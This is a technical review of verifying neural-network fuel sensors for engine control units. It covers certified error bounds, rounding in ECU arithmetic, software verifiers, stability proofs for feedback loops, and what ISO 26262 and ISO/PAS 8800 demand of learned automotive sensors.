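These methods do not transfer directly to a fuel sensor, which has one output and no classes. Interval-based training for classifiers uses bounds on the differences between the scores of competing classes, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains. However, the robust squared error needs only a lower and an upper limit on the sensor's output, so developers could take these limits from most of the newer methods. Doing so might recover some of the 4 points of accuracy, but this is untested on injection data.

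The closest parallel in regression, which estimates a number, again comes from power grids. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units and penalised the largest possible violation of the grid's operating limits. They used only the ordinary losses for the first 50 of 1,000 passes through the data, then added the certified bounds in two stages, at passes 50 and 300. For the networks that predict generator settings, this reduced the certified worst violation of the power limits by at least 55%. All their networks came within 4.2% of the optimal cost, and they report no loss of predictive performance.

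Unlike those in the fuel study, these bounds cover the whole range of demand, which is possible because the operating limits are known everywhere. The penalty also applies only where an output could break a limit, whereas robust training of the fuel sensor penalises every widening of the interval. That may explain the smaller loss of accuracy, which is similar to the result of targeted training. A fuel-sensor developer could use the same approach for known physical limits, such as the most fuel that an injector can deliver in a given opening time.

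Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the readings many times, runs the network on each noisy version and averages the estimates. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies it to models that predict movement, without retraining them. Zhang and Frank consider certified robustness still less explored for regression than for classification. They obtained tighter guarantees by also measuring how steeply the averaged estimate changes, and tested the method on estimating the rotation of images of handwritten digits.

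Their guarantee limits how far a disturbance can move the estimate, not how far the estimate is from the truth. In practice it holds only with high probability, because the averages come from samples. An engine controller would have to run the network many times for each injection, while the robust fuel sensor needs only one run.

Verification papers still cite the fuel study, for example *Clip-and-Verify* (2025). But nobody appears to have published a replication on another injector or engine, or tested a newer training method on the same data. The measured benefit of robust training for an engine sensor therefore comes from one team's work on one data set. The code for the dual bound is public, but the injection data do not appear to be.

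## Does the proof still hold in the control unit and in the running engine?

A certified bound applies to a single evaluation of the network's formula with exact numbers. An ECU rounds its numbers, so its estimates differ slightly from the formula's. It also runs the network repeatedly while its own commands change the engine. Developers can bound the rounding error and add it to the certified bound. The feedback loop needs a separate proof, and researchers have so far published such proofs for simplified models of boilers and vehicles.

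### How a control unit rounds

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so one operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, about 6 parts in 100 million. A small term can be lost when it is added to a large one. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, whereas the 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Both examples come from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025).

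In fixed-point code, the rounding error has the same absolute size for large and small numbers. To save memory and time, developers quantise a network by converting its weights, and often its readings, to a lower precision, typically eight-bit integers.

Rounding readings to eight bits can break the assumptions of a proof. Eight bits distinguish 256 values, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the steps are 0.39% wide and rounding shifts a reading by up to about 0.2%. Wong and colleagues allowed only 0.1% for the single reading in their fuel-injection sensor, so an eight-bit version could receive a value outside the perturbation set even if the physical sensor had no noise. They allowed 1% for the time series, and rounding would use up a fifth of that. A developer could enlarge the perturbation set to 0.3% for the single reading and repeat the proof, or use finer steps. With twelve bits, the rounding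 error is at most about 0.012%.

Rounding inside the network can also break a bound. The invented network used earlier to compare verification methods was

ŷ = 0.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.05)

and its exact maximum was 0.75 for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a code generator stores every number as a multiple of 1/128, rounded to the nearest. An input of 0.6 becomes 77, and the constants 0.5, 0.9 and 0.05 become 64, 115 and 6. If both inputs are 0.6, the program computes

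64 + (77 + 77 − 115) − (77 − 77 + 6) = 97

The estimate is 97/128, or 0.758, which is above the proved maximum.

Overflow causes a larger error. The largest signed eight-bit integer is 127. If the program caps every intermediate result at that value, 77 + 77 gives 127 instead of 154, and the estimate drops to 70/128, or 0.55. Computing 77 − 115 + 77 avoids the overflow, so a code generator can change the result by reordering a sum. Keeping intermediate sums in wider integers prevents the overflow.

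### Adding the rounding error to the bound

Suppose the program and the exact formula never differ by more than δ anywhere in the perturbation set. Then

worst-case error of the program ≤ certified bound + δ

In the eight-bit example, each input and constant is off by at most 1/256. Each ReLU receives three such numbers, so δ is at most 6/256, or 0.023, provided nothing overflows. The program's estimate therefore cannot exceed 0.773. This is easier to handle for a sensor than for a classifier, because a tiny δ changes a sensor's estimate only slightly but can change which class a classifier picks.

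For floating-point code, numerical analysis supplies a standard limit on δ. The rounding error of a sum of n products is at most about

n · u · (|w₁·x₁| + … + |w_n·x_n|)

where u is the relative error of one operation. The invented linear sensor from the previous section had 40 readings and weights of ±0.3. With every reading at 1, the limit in 32-bit arithmetic is 0.00003, some 4,000 times smaller than the 0.12 that the worst noise can add. In 16-bit floating point, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit is 0.23, about twice the effect of the noise. The actual rounding error would nearly always be far smaller, but a proof has to allow for the limit.

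Experiments with image classifiers show the same pattern. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a verifier that computes with exact fractions and whose correctness has a machine-checked proof. A 32-bit network still misjudged some certified images after a permitted disturbance, but only when the disturbance was between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. A search found no false certificates at the disturbance sizes normally used for these networks.

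Murray then added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit-recognition network and made the next layer subtract the effect. Mathematically, the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers made rounding errors about a million times bigger. The altered network still recognised 98.33% of the test images, compared with 98.40% for the original, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. Although this was a deliberate attack, any network whose large internal values cancel has the same weakness, so engine developers have a reason to check the size of intermediate results.

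Murray's own method computes a limit on the rounding error for the whole perturbation set. On the unaltered digit network, the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On a harder set of colour photographs, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measuring the rounding in a 64-bit run raised the share to 27.52%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. The method handles ReLU networks, but only classifiers, so a fuel sensor would need an adapted version.

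Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum among them, all of which took part in the 2026 competition. The problem has been known since at least 2020, when Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims, as reported in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

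A verifier that controls its own rounding may still bound only the exact formula. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the team tested. On parallel hardware, the order of operations can vary from one run to the next. An ECU that runs compiled code in a fixed order avoids this variation, but the compiler may still choose a different order from the training software.

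Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic an interesting alternative because its rounding error has a known limit. A developer who uses it must analyse the fixed-point version itself, because verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones (*Getting a-Round Guarantees*, 2022).

Toolmakers rely on testing instead. dSPACE recommends back-to-back tests after quantisation, but these measure δ only at the tested readings. Two eight-bit inputs have 65,536 possible readings, so a developer can test them all. Four inputs have 4.3 billion, and forty have about 10⁹⁶.

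### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers analyse the C code, including its number formats and order of operations, instead of the formula. A faulty conversion between number types in other software once destroyed a $370 million rocket (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*).

They also show that a property of a formula can fail in the program that computes it. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at the slightly larger x = 15.000003. A sensor that uses this function could therefore be proved monotonic as a formula and still not be monotonic when it runs. ReLU causes no rounding of its own because it either keeps a number or replaces it with zero.

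To find out whether software verifiers can handle such code, Manino and colleagues wrote 912 C programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the expected answer for each one: 450 programs have the required property and 462 violate it. Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of computing time per program. On average they answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. These four gave the most correct answers:

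| Verifier | Correct proofs | Real violations found | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 0 | 10 |

A safety engineer needs correct proofs above all, but the best tool produced them for only 76 (17%) of the 450 fault-free programs. False alarms waste time, but PeSCo's ten false proofs would have let faulty programs pass.

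In the programs closest to a learned sensor, a network with one input approximates a known curve, and the verifier must show that the error stays below a limit. CBMC answered 45 of these 96 tasks correctly, ESBMC answered only the six simplest, and the other tools answered none. Verifiers that work on the network's formula rather than the program routinely handle far larger networks. Newer software verifiers are not always better, as the 2025 version of ESBMC answered 231 of the 912 tasks correctly and ten wrongly, while the 2026 version answered 114 correctly and none wrongly.

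Some of the programs came from the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, so the formula and the code can be compared directly. In 206 of 208 tasks, a violation found in the formula also occurred in the C program. That suggests rounding seldom changes the answer, but the comparison covers only violations. Where the competition's tools had proved a property, Manino and colleagues had to trust the proof.

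### From a proved tolerance to fixed-point code

Another approach is to decide how much rounding error the system can tolerate and then generate code that stays within that limit. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) does this for networks that act as controllers.

They first check whether the safety rule leaves any room for error. Their simplest example is a robot that can only drive towards a wall. It is at distance p and chooses a speed v once every T seconds, and the rule is T·v ≤ p. Right in front of the wall the only safe speed is zero, so even the slightest upward rounding causes a collision, and no finite precision is enough. If the robot can also reverse, it can compensate, and the rule then leaves room for error.

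The second step verifies the network together with an error ε of up to δ in its command. For the robot, the property to prove is

T · (f(p) + ε) ≤ p for every allowed distance p and every ε between −δ and δ

An ordinary verifier can check this, treating ε as an extra input.

In the third step, a program called Daisy chooses the number of bits for each variable so that the rounding error provably stays below δ. With a tolerance of 0.25, the robot's controller needed at most 17 bits and 30 clock cycles. A uniform 32-bit version took 68 cycles and had a rounding error of 0.000005, far smaller than necessary.

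Teuber and colleagues' automotive example is an adaptive cruise control whose network has 256 ReLU units and more than 12,000 parameters. The existing safety proof had no tolerance for error, because it relied on the car braking with exactly its maximum force. They revised the rule and proved that the network stays safe, with no time limit, for errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration command. Verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without the error, and generating the code took another hour and a half.

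The savings were small, however. The code still needed 31 or 32 bits per variable and ran no faster than a uniform 32-bit version. That many bits seems excessive for such a generous tolerance, which suggests that Daisy greatly overestimates rounding errors for a network of this size. The code was also intended for FPGAs (chips with configurable circuits), not for an ECU.

A developer could apply the same idea to a fuel sensor. Suppose the specification allows a rounding error of 0.01 of full scale. In the invented linear sensor, the absolute values of the weights add up to 12, so rounding the readings to b binary digits after the point shifts the estimate by at most 12 · 2^−(b+1). This limit is about 0.012 for nine digits and 0.006 for ten, so the readings need at least ten. Rounding in the weights and sums can add further error, which this calculation does not include.

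### A small error can keep the loop swinging

Even a proved sensor that is implemented perfectly can disturb the control loop, because its estimate changes the command to the engine, and the engine's response changes the next reading.

Suppose the target is again 20 mg of fuel per injection, and let d be the deviation of the true quantity from the target. The sensor's error is 2·d for deviations of up to 0.5 mg either way, and a constant 1 mg in the same direction beyond that. The sensor is therefore exactly right at the target and never wrong by more than 1 mg. The controller corrects the whole apparent deviation at each step:

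next d = d − (d + error) = −error

Starting from 0.1 mg, the deviation becomes −0.2, 0.4, −0.8, 1, −1, 1 mg and so on, and the fuel quantity swings between 19 and 21 mg forever. With a perfect sensor, the same controller would remove the deviation in one step.

If the controller corrects only half the apparent deviation, a real deviation of 0.1 mg becomes −0.05 mg, then 0.025 mg, and the loop settles. Stability therefore depends on how steeply the estimate responds to a real change and how strongly the controller reacts, as well as on the size of the error.

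The bound is still useful, because it limits the swings in this example to 1 mg either way. In general it gives such a limit only if the loop would be stable with a perfect sensor. The bound must also hold at every operating point the engine reaches. If the swings push the readings outside the perturbation sets that the proof covers, the sensor's error may grow and make the swings larger.

### Why memory needs a different argument

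In a recurrent network, such as Mazda's LSTM sensor, errors can also build up because the estimate depends on stored values as well as current readings. For example, if a unit keeps 90% of its stored value at each step and adds a new reading that is always 0.01 too high, the stored value ends up 0.1 too high. If the unit keeps 100%, the error grows without limit.

A verifier can treat a fixed number of steps as one large network, but an hour of driving at 100 estimates a second has 360,000 steps. Engineers therefore need a proof that the effect of old errors on the network fades over time. One established criterion, input-to-state stability, requires bounded disturbances to cause only bounded changes in the stored values. Meeting this criterion does not guarantee a stable feedback loop, because a stable network and a stable engine can form an unstable loop.

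### The Lur'e–Postnikov analysis

Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, analyse the whole loop at once. Their loop consists of a linear model of the plant (the machine being controlled), a controller with limited output, and a recurrent virtual sensor that supplies one of the controller's inputs. They write all three as a single system, here without its constant terms:

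x_next = A·x + B·p

q = C·x + D·p

p = φ(q)

The vector x contains the internal values of the plant, controller and network, and the matrices A to D describe the linear part of the system. All the nonlinearity is in φ, which applies a fixed function to each component of q separately. This form is named after Lur'e and Postnikov.

The method requires only that each curve's slope and its ratio φ(q)/q lie between 0 and 1. The S-shaped function tanh, common in recurrent networks, meets both conditions, as does an actuator limit.

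An invented loop with a single variable shows why such facts can be enough:

x_next = 0.5·x − 1.2·tanh(x)

Since tanh(x) lies between 0 and x, the next value is between −0.7 and 0.5 times the current one. Its square is therefore at most 49% of the previous square, and x shrinks to zero from any starting point. The square is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step.

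Hilgert and Schwung use a more elaborate Lyapunov function, with a quadratic part for the internal values and a part made of areas under the curves. Whether it always falls depends on a matrix G, built from A to D and from adjustable coefficients in the function. The condition is

vᵀ·G·v < 0 for every vector v other than zero

This is a linear matrix inequality, which standard software can solve. If the software finds suitable coefficients, the loop returns to its resting point from every starting state.

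Standard LSTM networks and the simpler gated recurrent units (GRUs) do not fit this scheme. They contain gates, which multiply one changing signal by another to control how much the network remembers. The area under a curve has a clear meaning for one variable. For a product of two variables it generally depends on the path taken, so the Lyapunov function has no definite value. Hilgert and Schwung therefore designed a network in which the share of the old value that each unit keeps is a constant, fixed in training:

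new value = (1 − s) · candidate + s · old value

They compared its accuracy with that of the usual designs by predicting the remaining life of jet engines, capped at 120. Their network's typical error was 20.7, against 19.4 for the GRU, 21.2 for the LSTM and 23.9 for a network without memory. The spread between trials was about 2.5 for both their network and the GRU, so the new design seems to lose little accuracy. The stability analysis did not use the jet-engine data.

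Hilgert and Schwung used a linearised boiler model with three internal values and a neural-network sensor with three hidden units that estimates one of the boiler's outputs. The solver found suitable coefficients, and the simulated loop behaved much as it did with a real measurement. The solver worked to a tolerance of 0.00001, so Hilgert and Schwung confirm stability only within its numerical accuracy, and rounding again weakens the proof.

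The test could have failed even if the loop were stable, because the method treats all curves that meet the two conditions alike. If the invented loop used 0.5·tanh(x) with a factor of −1.6, the next value would be between −0.3 and 0.5 times the current one, and the loop would be stable. Someone who knew only that the curve's ratio lies between 0 and 1 would have to allow for −1.1 times the current value and could not prove that the loop was stable.

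The method has other limitations. The matrix inequality grows with the square of the number of stored values, and complex tasks may need larger networks than usual because the gates are simpler. The proof also assumes that the linear model is correct. Finally, a stable loop can still be inaccurate. For example, if the sensor always reads 10% low, the engine can settle smoothly at the wrong fuel quantity.

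### Passing an interval to the controller

Engineers can give the controller a range of possible values and design it to be stable for all of them, without analysing the network's inner workings. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies this to steering. A network estimates from a camera image how strongly the tyres resist sideways slip, which depends on the road surface and the weather.

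The method uses randomised smoothing, but takes the median of the noisy estimates instead of the average. If a disturbance has an overall size of at most half the standard deviation of the added noise, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy estimates. For a disturbance as large as the standard deviation, the range runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile. The interval given to the controller must also cover the median plus or minus β, the largest error that the median is assumed to have on an undisturbed image, so the method extends the percentile range wherever it does not reach that far. The controller chooses a speed and steering response that are stable for every value in the interval, so the car drives more slowly when the interval is wider.

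The team tested this on a vehicle model with images from a driving simulator and two collections of real road photographs. Disturbed images made the unprotected system unstable on all three, with a score of 200, where 0 means stable. With the intervals, the score was 0. A variant that sorted images into weather classes scored 6.4 on the simulator images. The protection barely reduced speed, which on the simulator images was 16.8 both for the protected system under attack and for the unprotected system in normal driving.

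This approach works with any network, including one with standard gates, and needs no linear model of it, but the interval must always contain the true value. Hilgert and Schwung require a special type of network instead of this error bound. For the fuel sensor, the required interval is known only around the measured test points. The controller also changes the quantity being estimated from one injection to the next, whereas the road surface stays the same however the car steers.

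### Joining the two proofs

The proof about the network and the proof about the loop have to fit together exactly. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split the task into two statements:

1. The network has property P.
2. Any controller with property P keeps the system safe.

A neural-network verifier proves the first, and a theorem prover, which checks every step of a mathematical argument, proves the second. Their language, Vehicle, translates one definition of P for both tools. In earlier work by Teuber and others, people had to combine the two results by hand.

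Their example is a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, and a network corrects the car's sideways speed using the current and previous readings, s₁ and s₀. Property P is

|correction + 2·s₁ − s₀| < 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25

The network may therefore differ from the simple formula s₀ − 2·s₁ by up to 1.25. Working through the car's equations of motion, everything else cancels, and the next position depends only on the change in the wind, three times the sensor error at most, and the network's deviation:

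|next position| < 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 1.25 = 3

If the position stays within 3 units of the centre, the reading stays within 3.25, which is the range that property P covers. The conditions for the next step are then met again, so the car stays on the road for ever. However, nobody has shown that a controller using the fuel sensor would keep the engine within the range where the sensor's bound applies.

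The network in this example is a controller, but P could equally be a limit on a sensor's error. Developers could also prove the property with a limit of 1.24, which leaves 0.01 for rounding in the code. Daggitt and colleagues used four theorem provers to prove that the car is safe, and one of the four to prove that a medical device with continuous dynamics is safe.

### What an engine would add

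None of these loop proofs covers a real engine. The boiler and the vehicles are mathematical models, and the boiler model is linear. An engine responds differently at each speed and load, exhaust takes time to reach the sensors, and injectors and turbochargers age. A proof for one linear model would hold only near one operating point of one engine, and only if the model's error were small or included in the analysis.

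Engineers could reasonably start with idling, where speed and load vary little. They could measure a linear model on a test bench and apply the Lur'e–Postnikov condition to it. Mazda's sensor has only ten LSTM units, which keeps the calculation manageable, but it uses standard gates, so its developers would have to retrain it in the modified form. A fuel sensor built from ReLU units has no gates, and a ReLU meets the same two conditions as tanh. For either sensor, engineers would still have to show that the measured model describes every engine in the series closely enough.

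## What do road-vehicle standards require?

Three road-vehicle standards, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, require developers to test a learned sensor and to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough for its task. Their published requirements do not include a mathematical proof of the sensor's largest error, although a proof can count as evidence. The standards are voluntary, but carmakers commonly hold their suppliers to ISO 26262. European law adds binding rules on emissions, while the EU's AI Act affects cars only indirectly.

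### Faults and weak performance

ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken wire, a defective memory cell or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm from a function that works as built but performs inadequately. For example, an undamaged camera with correct software may miss a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) summarize ISO 26262 as the question of whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly, and ISO 21448 as the question of whether the specified function is safe enough.

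A fuel sensor might read 15% low whenever the engine is cold because its training data contained few cold starts, even though the ECU stores every weight and performs every multiplication correctly. If the specification limits the error to 10%, engineers could call this a systematic fault under ISO 26262. But the standard's methods for finding such faults are designed to find mistakes in a design or a line of code, and this sensor has neither. The draft of the next edition also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken.

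The concepts of ISO 21448 fit this case better. The sensor has a functional insufficiency, a weakness present from the beginning, and the cold start is the triggering condition that exposes it.

ISO 21448 does not apply to engine control because it is meant for functions whose safety depends on awareness of the situation around the vehicle, such as emergency braking. ISO gives an ECU that uses AI to optimise its performance as an example of a system outside ISO 21448 but inside ISO/PAS 8800. A fuel sensor does not optimise performance, but like that ECU, it does not monitor the vehicle's surroundings. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, likewise consider ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for functions without complex sensors such as cameras or radar. Developers of a learned engine sensor therefore use the SOTIF concepts through ISO/PAS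 8800, which covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors.

ISO 26262 covers fire and heat only if a malfunctioning electronic system directly causes them. For example, if a catalyst overheated because a neural-network sensor estimated exhaust temperature imprecisely, engineers could dispute whether the imprecision was a malfunction. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they would not need to settle that question, provided they had assigned the sensor a safety requirement in the hazard analysis.

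Skoglund and colleagues also explain that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and every component without a trained model, even one inside the AI system. For the fuel sensor, ISO 26262 would cover the program that filters and scales the readings, the injection controller and the E-Gas torque monitor. ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network's weights. ISO adds that ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for some AI technologies, but a developer would have to justify relying on it alone for a network of 32 hidden units.

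### Which software rules carry over

The software rules are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018). They lead from written safety requirements through design and coding to tests of the finished software. A learned sensor consists of a short program and a long list of weights, and most of the rules suit the program much better than the weights:

| Demand | The program | The weights |
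|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Can specify every step | Can specify the permitted error, but not how to reach it |
| Coding rules such as MISRA | Apply in full | Nothing to check |
| Review by another engineer | A reviewer can follow the loops | A reviewer cannot tell a good weight from a bad one |
| Test coverage | Easy to achieve | Almost meaningless |
| Version and change control | Applies in full | Applies, and should include the training data |

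ISO 26262 calls for engineers to measure how much of a program their tests execute, and from ASIL B upwards it highly recommends that the tests take every branch both ways. In a conventional program, tests can miss a mistake in a branch they never take. A ReLU network, however, has only one kind of branch, the ReLU itself. If the program loops over its hidden units, a single reading that switches some units on and leaves others off takes this branch both ways, so one test gives full branch coverage.

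Writing out the code for each unit separately hardly makes branch coverage more informative. In the invented network used earlier to compare verification methods, the readings (0.50, 0.50) switch both units on and the readings (0.40, 0.48) switch both off, so these two tests cover every branch. They give estimates of 0.55 and 0.50, but noise can raise the estimate to 0.75, which neither test reveals.

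Equivalence classes have a similar weakness. These are groups of inputs that a program treats alike, so that one test can stand for the whole group. In hand-written code, the if-statements show where each group begins. In a ReLU network, each on-off pattern of the hidden units defines a group, and even a small network can have billions of them. Tests at the limits of the input range are still useful, because the power-grid networks had their largest errors at the edges of their training data.

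Part 6 also has rules for calibration data, the numbers that engineers set separately from the program. The cells of an engine map are calibration data, and engineers could manage a network's weights in the same way. Checking that each value is within its permitted range would detect a corrupted file but not a badly trained network.

### Trusting the tools

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers confidence in software tools. Engineers assign each tool a tool confidence level (TCL) based on whether a fault in it could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how likely they would be to notice. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. TCL3 applies when a fault could have either effect and would probably go unnoticed. Engineers then need evidence about the tool itself, such as systematic tests or a record that its maker followed a safety standard.

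A bug in the training program is less critical than one in the verifier, because a network with spoiled weights performs badly in an independent test. Back-to-back tests can expose many faults in a code generator. But if a verifier wrongly reports a bound of 10%, later tests are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because engineers use verifiers for readings that they cannot test.

Verifiers produced faulty answers in the 2026 verification contest, so verifier errors are a practical concern. A second, independently written verifier would make errors easier to notice and could justify a lower confidence level for each tool.

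ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on AI development frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build and train networks. It does not include specific guidance on tools that themselves use AI methods.

### The next edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 software rules are still current, but ISO is drafting a third edition. Its draft of the part on tools, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), entered a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, so voting ends in early January 2027.

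UL, a testing and certification company, predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new version would be published in 2027. It expected ISO to adapt the software rules to machine learning, extend the annex on configuration and add guidelines for training data. The published scope of the draft software part lists the same activities as the 2018 edition and does not mention machine learning, so it neither confirms nor rules out these changes.

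The draft exempts systems that are in production or development before its publication, but covers later changes to them. If a carmaker retrained the fuel sensor in an existing ECU, its engineers would have to decide which parts of the safety work to repeat.

ISO is also turning ISO/PAS 8800 into a full standard with several parts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), registered as a project on 7 October 2026, will set general requirements for all AI methods, and later parts can refine these requirements for machine learning. In June 2026, a working group began a report on automotive examples, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026).

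### The AI safety life cycle

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general limit on how often or how badly an AI system may err. ISO explains that the uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptable. Developers instead build an assurance argument, or safety case, for each project. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a software vendor's guide, places this argument at the start of the work, so that developers know early which evidence they will need. The rest of the life cycle runs roughly as follows:

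1. Vehicle engineers analyse the hazards under the older standards and assign safety requirements to the AI system.
2. Developers define the input space, meaning all the inputs for which the system has to work, and turn the assigned requirements into measurable ones.
3. They choose a type of model and the protection around it, such as a monitor.
4. They specify, collect and check the data.
5. They train the model, verify it on its own and then validate it as part of the larger system.
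6. They analyse the remaining errors and report any limits to the engineers of the larger system.
7. After release, they collect data from the field and re-examine the assurance argument.

Developers repeat these steps. For instance, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists weaknesses found in operation as a source of new safety requirements.

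### From a hazard to a permitted error

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out a gap at the start of this life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but there is no agreed way to do this for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions.

An error limit is easier to derive for an engine sensor, because only a few calculations separate its estimate from the torque. As a hypothetical example, suppose the hazard analysis allows at most 15% too much fuel. If the sensor's relative error is e, the controller injects the target quantity divided by 1 + e. The fuel stays within the limit only if 1 + e is at least 1/1.15, or about 0.87, so the sensor must never read more than 13% low.

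The input-space definition states where this limit has to hold. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) separates the conditions in the outside world from the form of the data. For a fuel sensor, the conditions are the operating range of speeds, loads, temperatures, fuels and injector ages. The form of the data includes the range, resolution and noise of each reading. The full requirement would then be that the estimate is at most 13% below the true quantity in every condition in the operating range and for every reading that the permitted noise could produce.

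If the sensor meets the requirement in only part of the input space, developers have to report this to the engineers of the larger system. Those engineers could then design the system to use a simpler formula outside that part, as Mazda's developers proposed for their turbocharger sensor.

### From traffic signs to fuel quantities

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the example for the British standards body BSI. It concerns a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. In the safety analysis, engineers start from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derive a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.

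A 95% success rate would be a poor requirement for a fuel sensor because, at 6,000 combustions a minute, the sensor could fail 300 times a minute. Sign-recognition software can miss a sign in a few images because the camera captures it again a moment later. An engine also tolerates a single wrong injection better than a long run of them, so a fuel-sensor requirement should limit both the size and the duration of an error.

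The fuel sensor's performance measure is simpler than the sign detector's, because relative error directly determines the excess fuel. For the sign detector, Hawkins combines missed signs, false detections and misplaced signs in one score, which must be at least 0.90. Engineers then have to show that this score guarantees the safety requirements, including one that the network locate each sign to within 1.2 metres.

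Hawkins sets data requirements under four headings, and each changes for a sensor with a few numerical inputs:

| Criterion | Traffic signs | Fuel sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images match the car's camera and show British signs | Data come from the same injector type, including worn ones |
| Accuracy | People draw a box around the whole sign | A laboratory instrument measures the fuel |
| Balance | Each type of sign appears equally often | Small injections are well represented, because relative errors are largest there |
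| Completeness | Every possible combination of weather, light and damage appears | Test-bench runs cover the operating range and go slightly beyond it |

Completeness is very hard to achieve for images. The example has six features, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each, which gives up to 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for all 43 types of sign would take about 74,000 images, but the collection had 52,000. Developers filled gaps with artificial images, including some from generative AI, and had to check samples of these for realism. An engineer at a test bench can set engine speed and load directly, but these quantities are continuous, so even a fine grid of measurements leaves gaps.

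A second person may spot an isolated mistake in an image label, but a laboratory instrument that reads 1% low shifts every training and test value in the same direction. The network learns this offset, and testing does not reveal it. Developers therefore have to add the instrument's uncertainty to any error or bound they report.

### A battery sensor under both documents

Skoglund and colleagues studied a network that is more like an engine sensor, an LSTM that estimates a car battery's state of charge from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. In their design, a conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. They stress that a monitor can take over all of the network's safety requirements only if it can intervene in every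 network failure. Otherwise, the network must still meet some of them.

ISO 26262 lists typical failures of ordinary sensors: values out of range, constant offsets, oscillation, and values that get stuck within the valid range. Skoglund and colleagues divided the measures against these failures between the monitor and the network. Developers can test the monitor by established methods, but to test the measures assigned to the network they need methods from ISO/PAS 8800, such as deliberately disturbing the inputs.

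In one such test, the researchers forced single bits of the input readings to 0 or 1 from the start of a battery discharge and compared the resulting estimates with the normal ones. Voltage faults caused the largest errors and temperature faults the smallest, even though bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature data more than the voltage or current data. The size of a sensor fault is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the estimates, and engineers have to run the faulty readings through the network to measure that effect.

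A simple range check would catch some of these faults. The readings were 64-bit floating-point numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If an exponent bit stuck at 1 alters a reading above 0.25, the result is always 1 or more, so the check would find it. An exponent bit stuck at 0 makes the reading smaller, sometimes almost zero, so the check would miss it. Both kinds of fault can change a reading by far more than the noise that the fuel-injection sensor's certified bound covers.

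### Is formal verification required?

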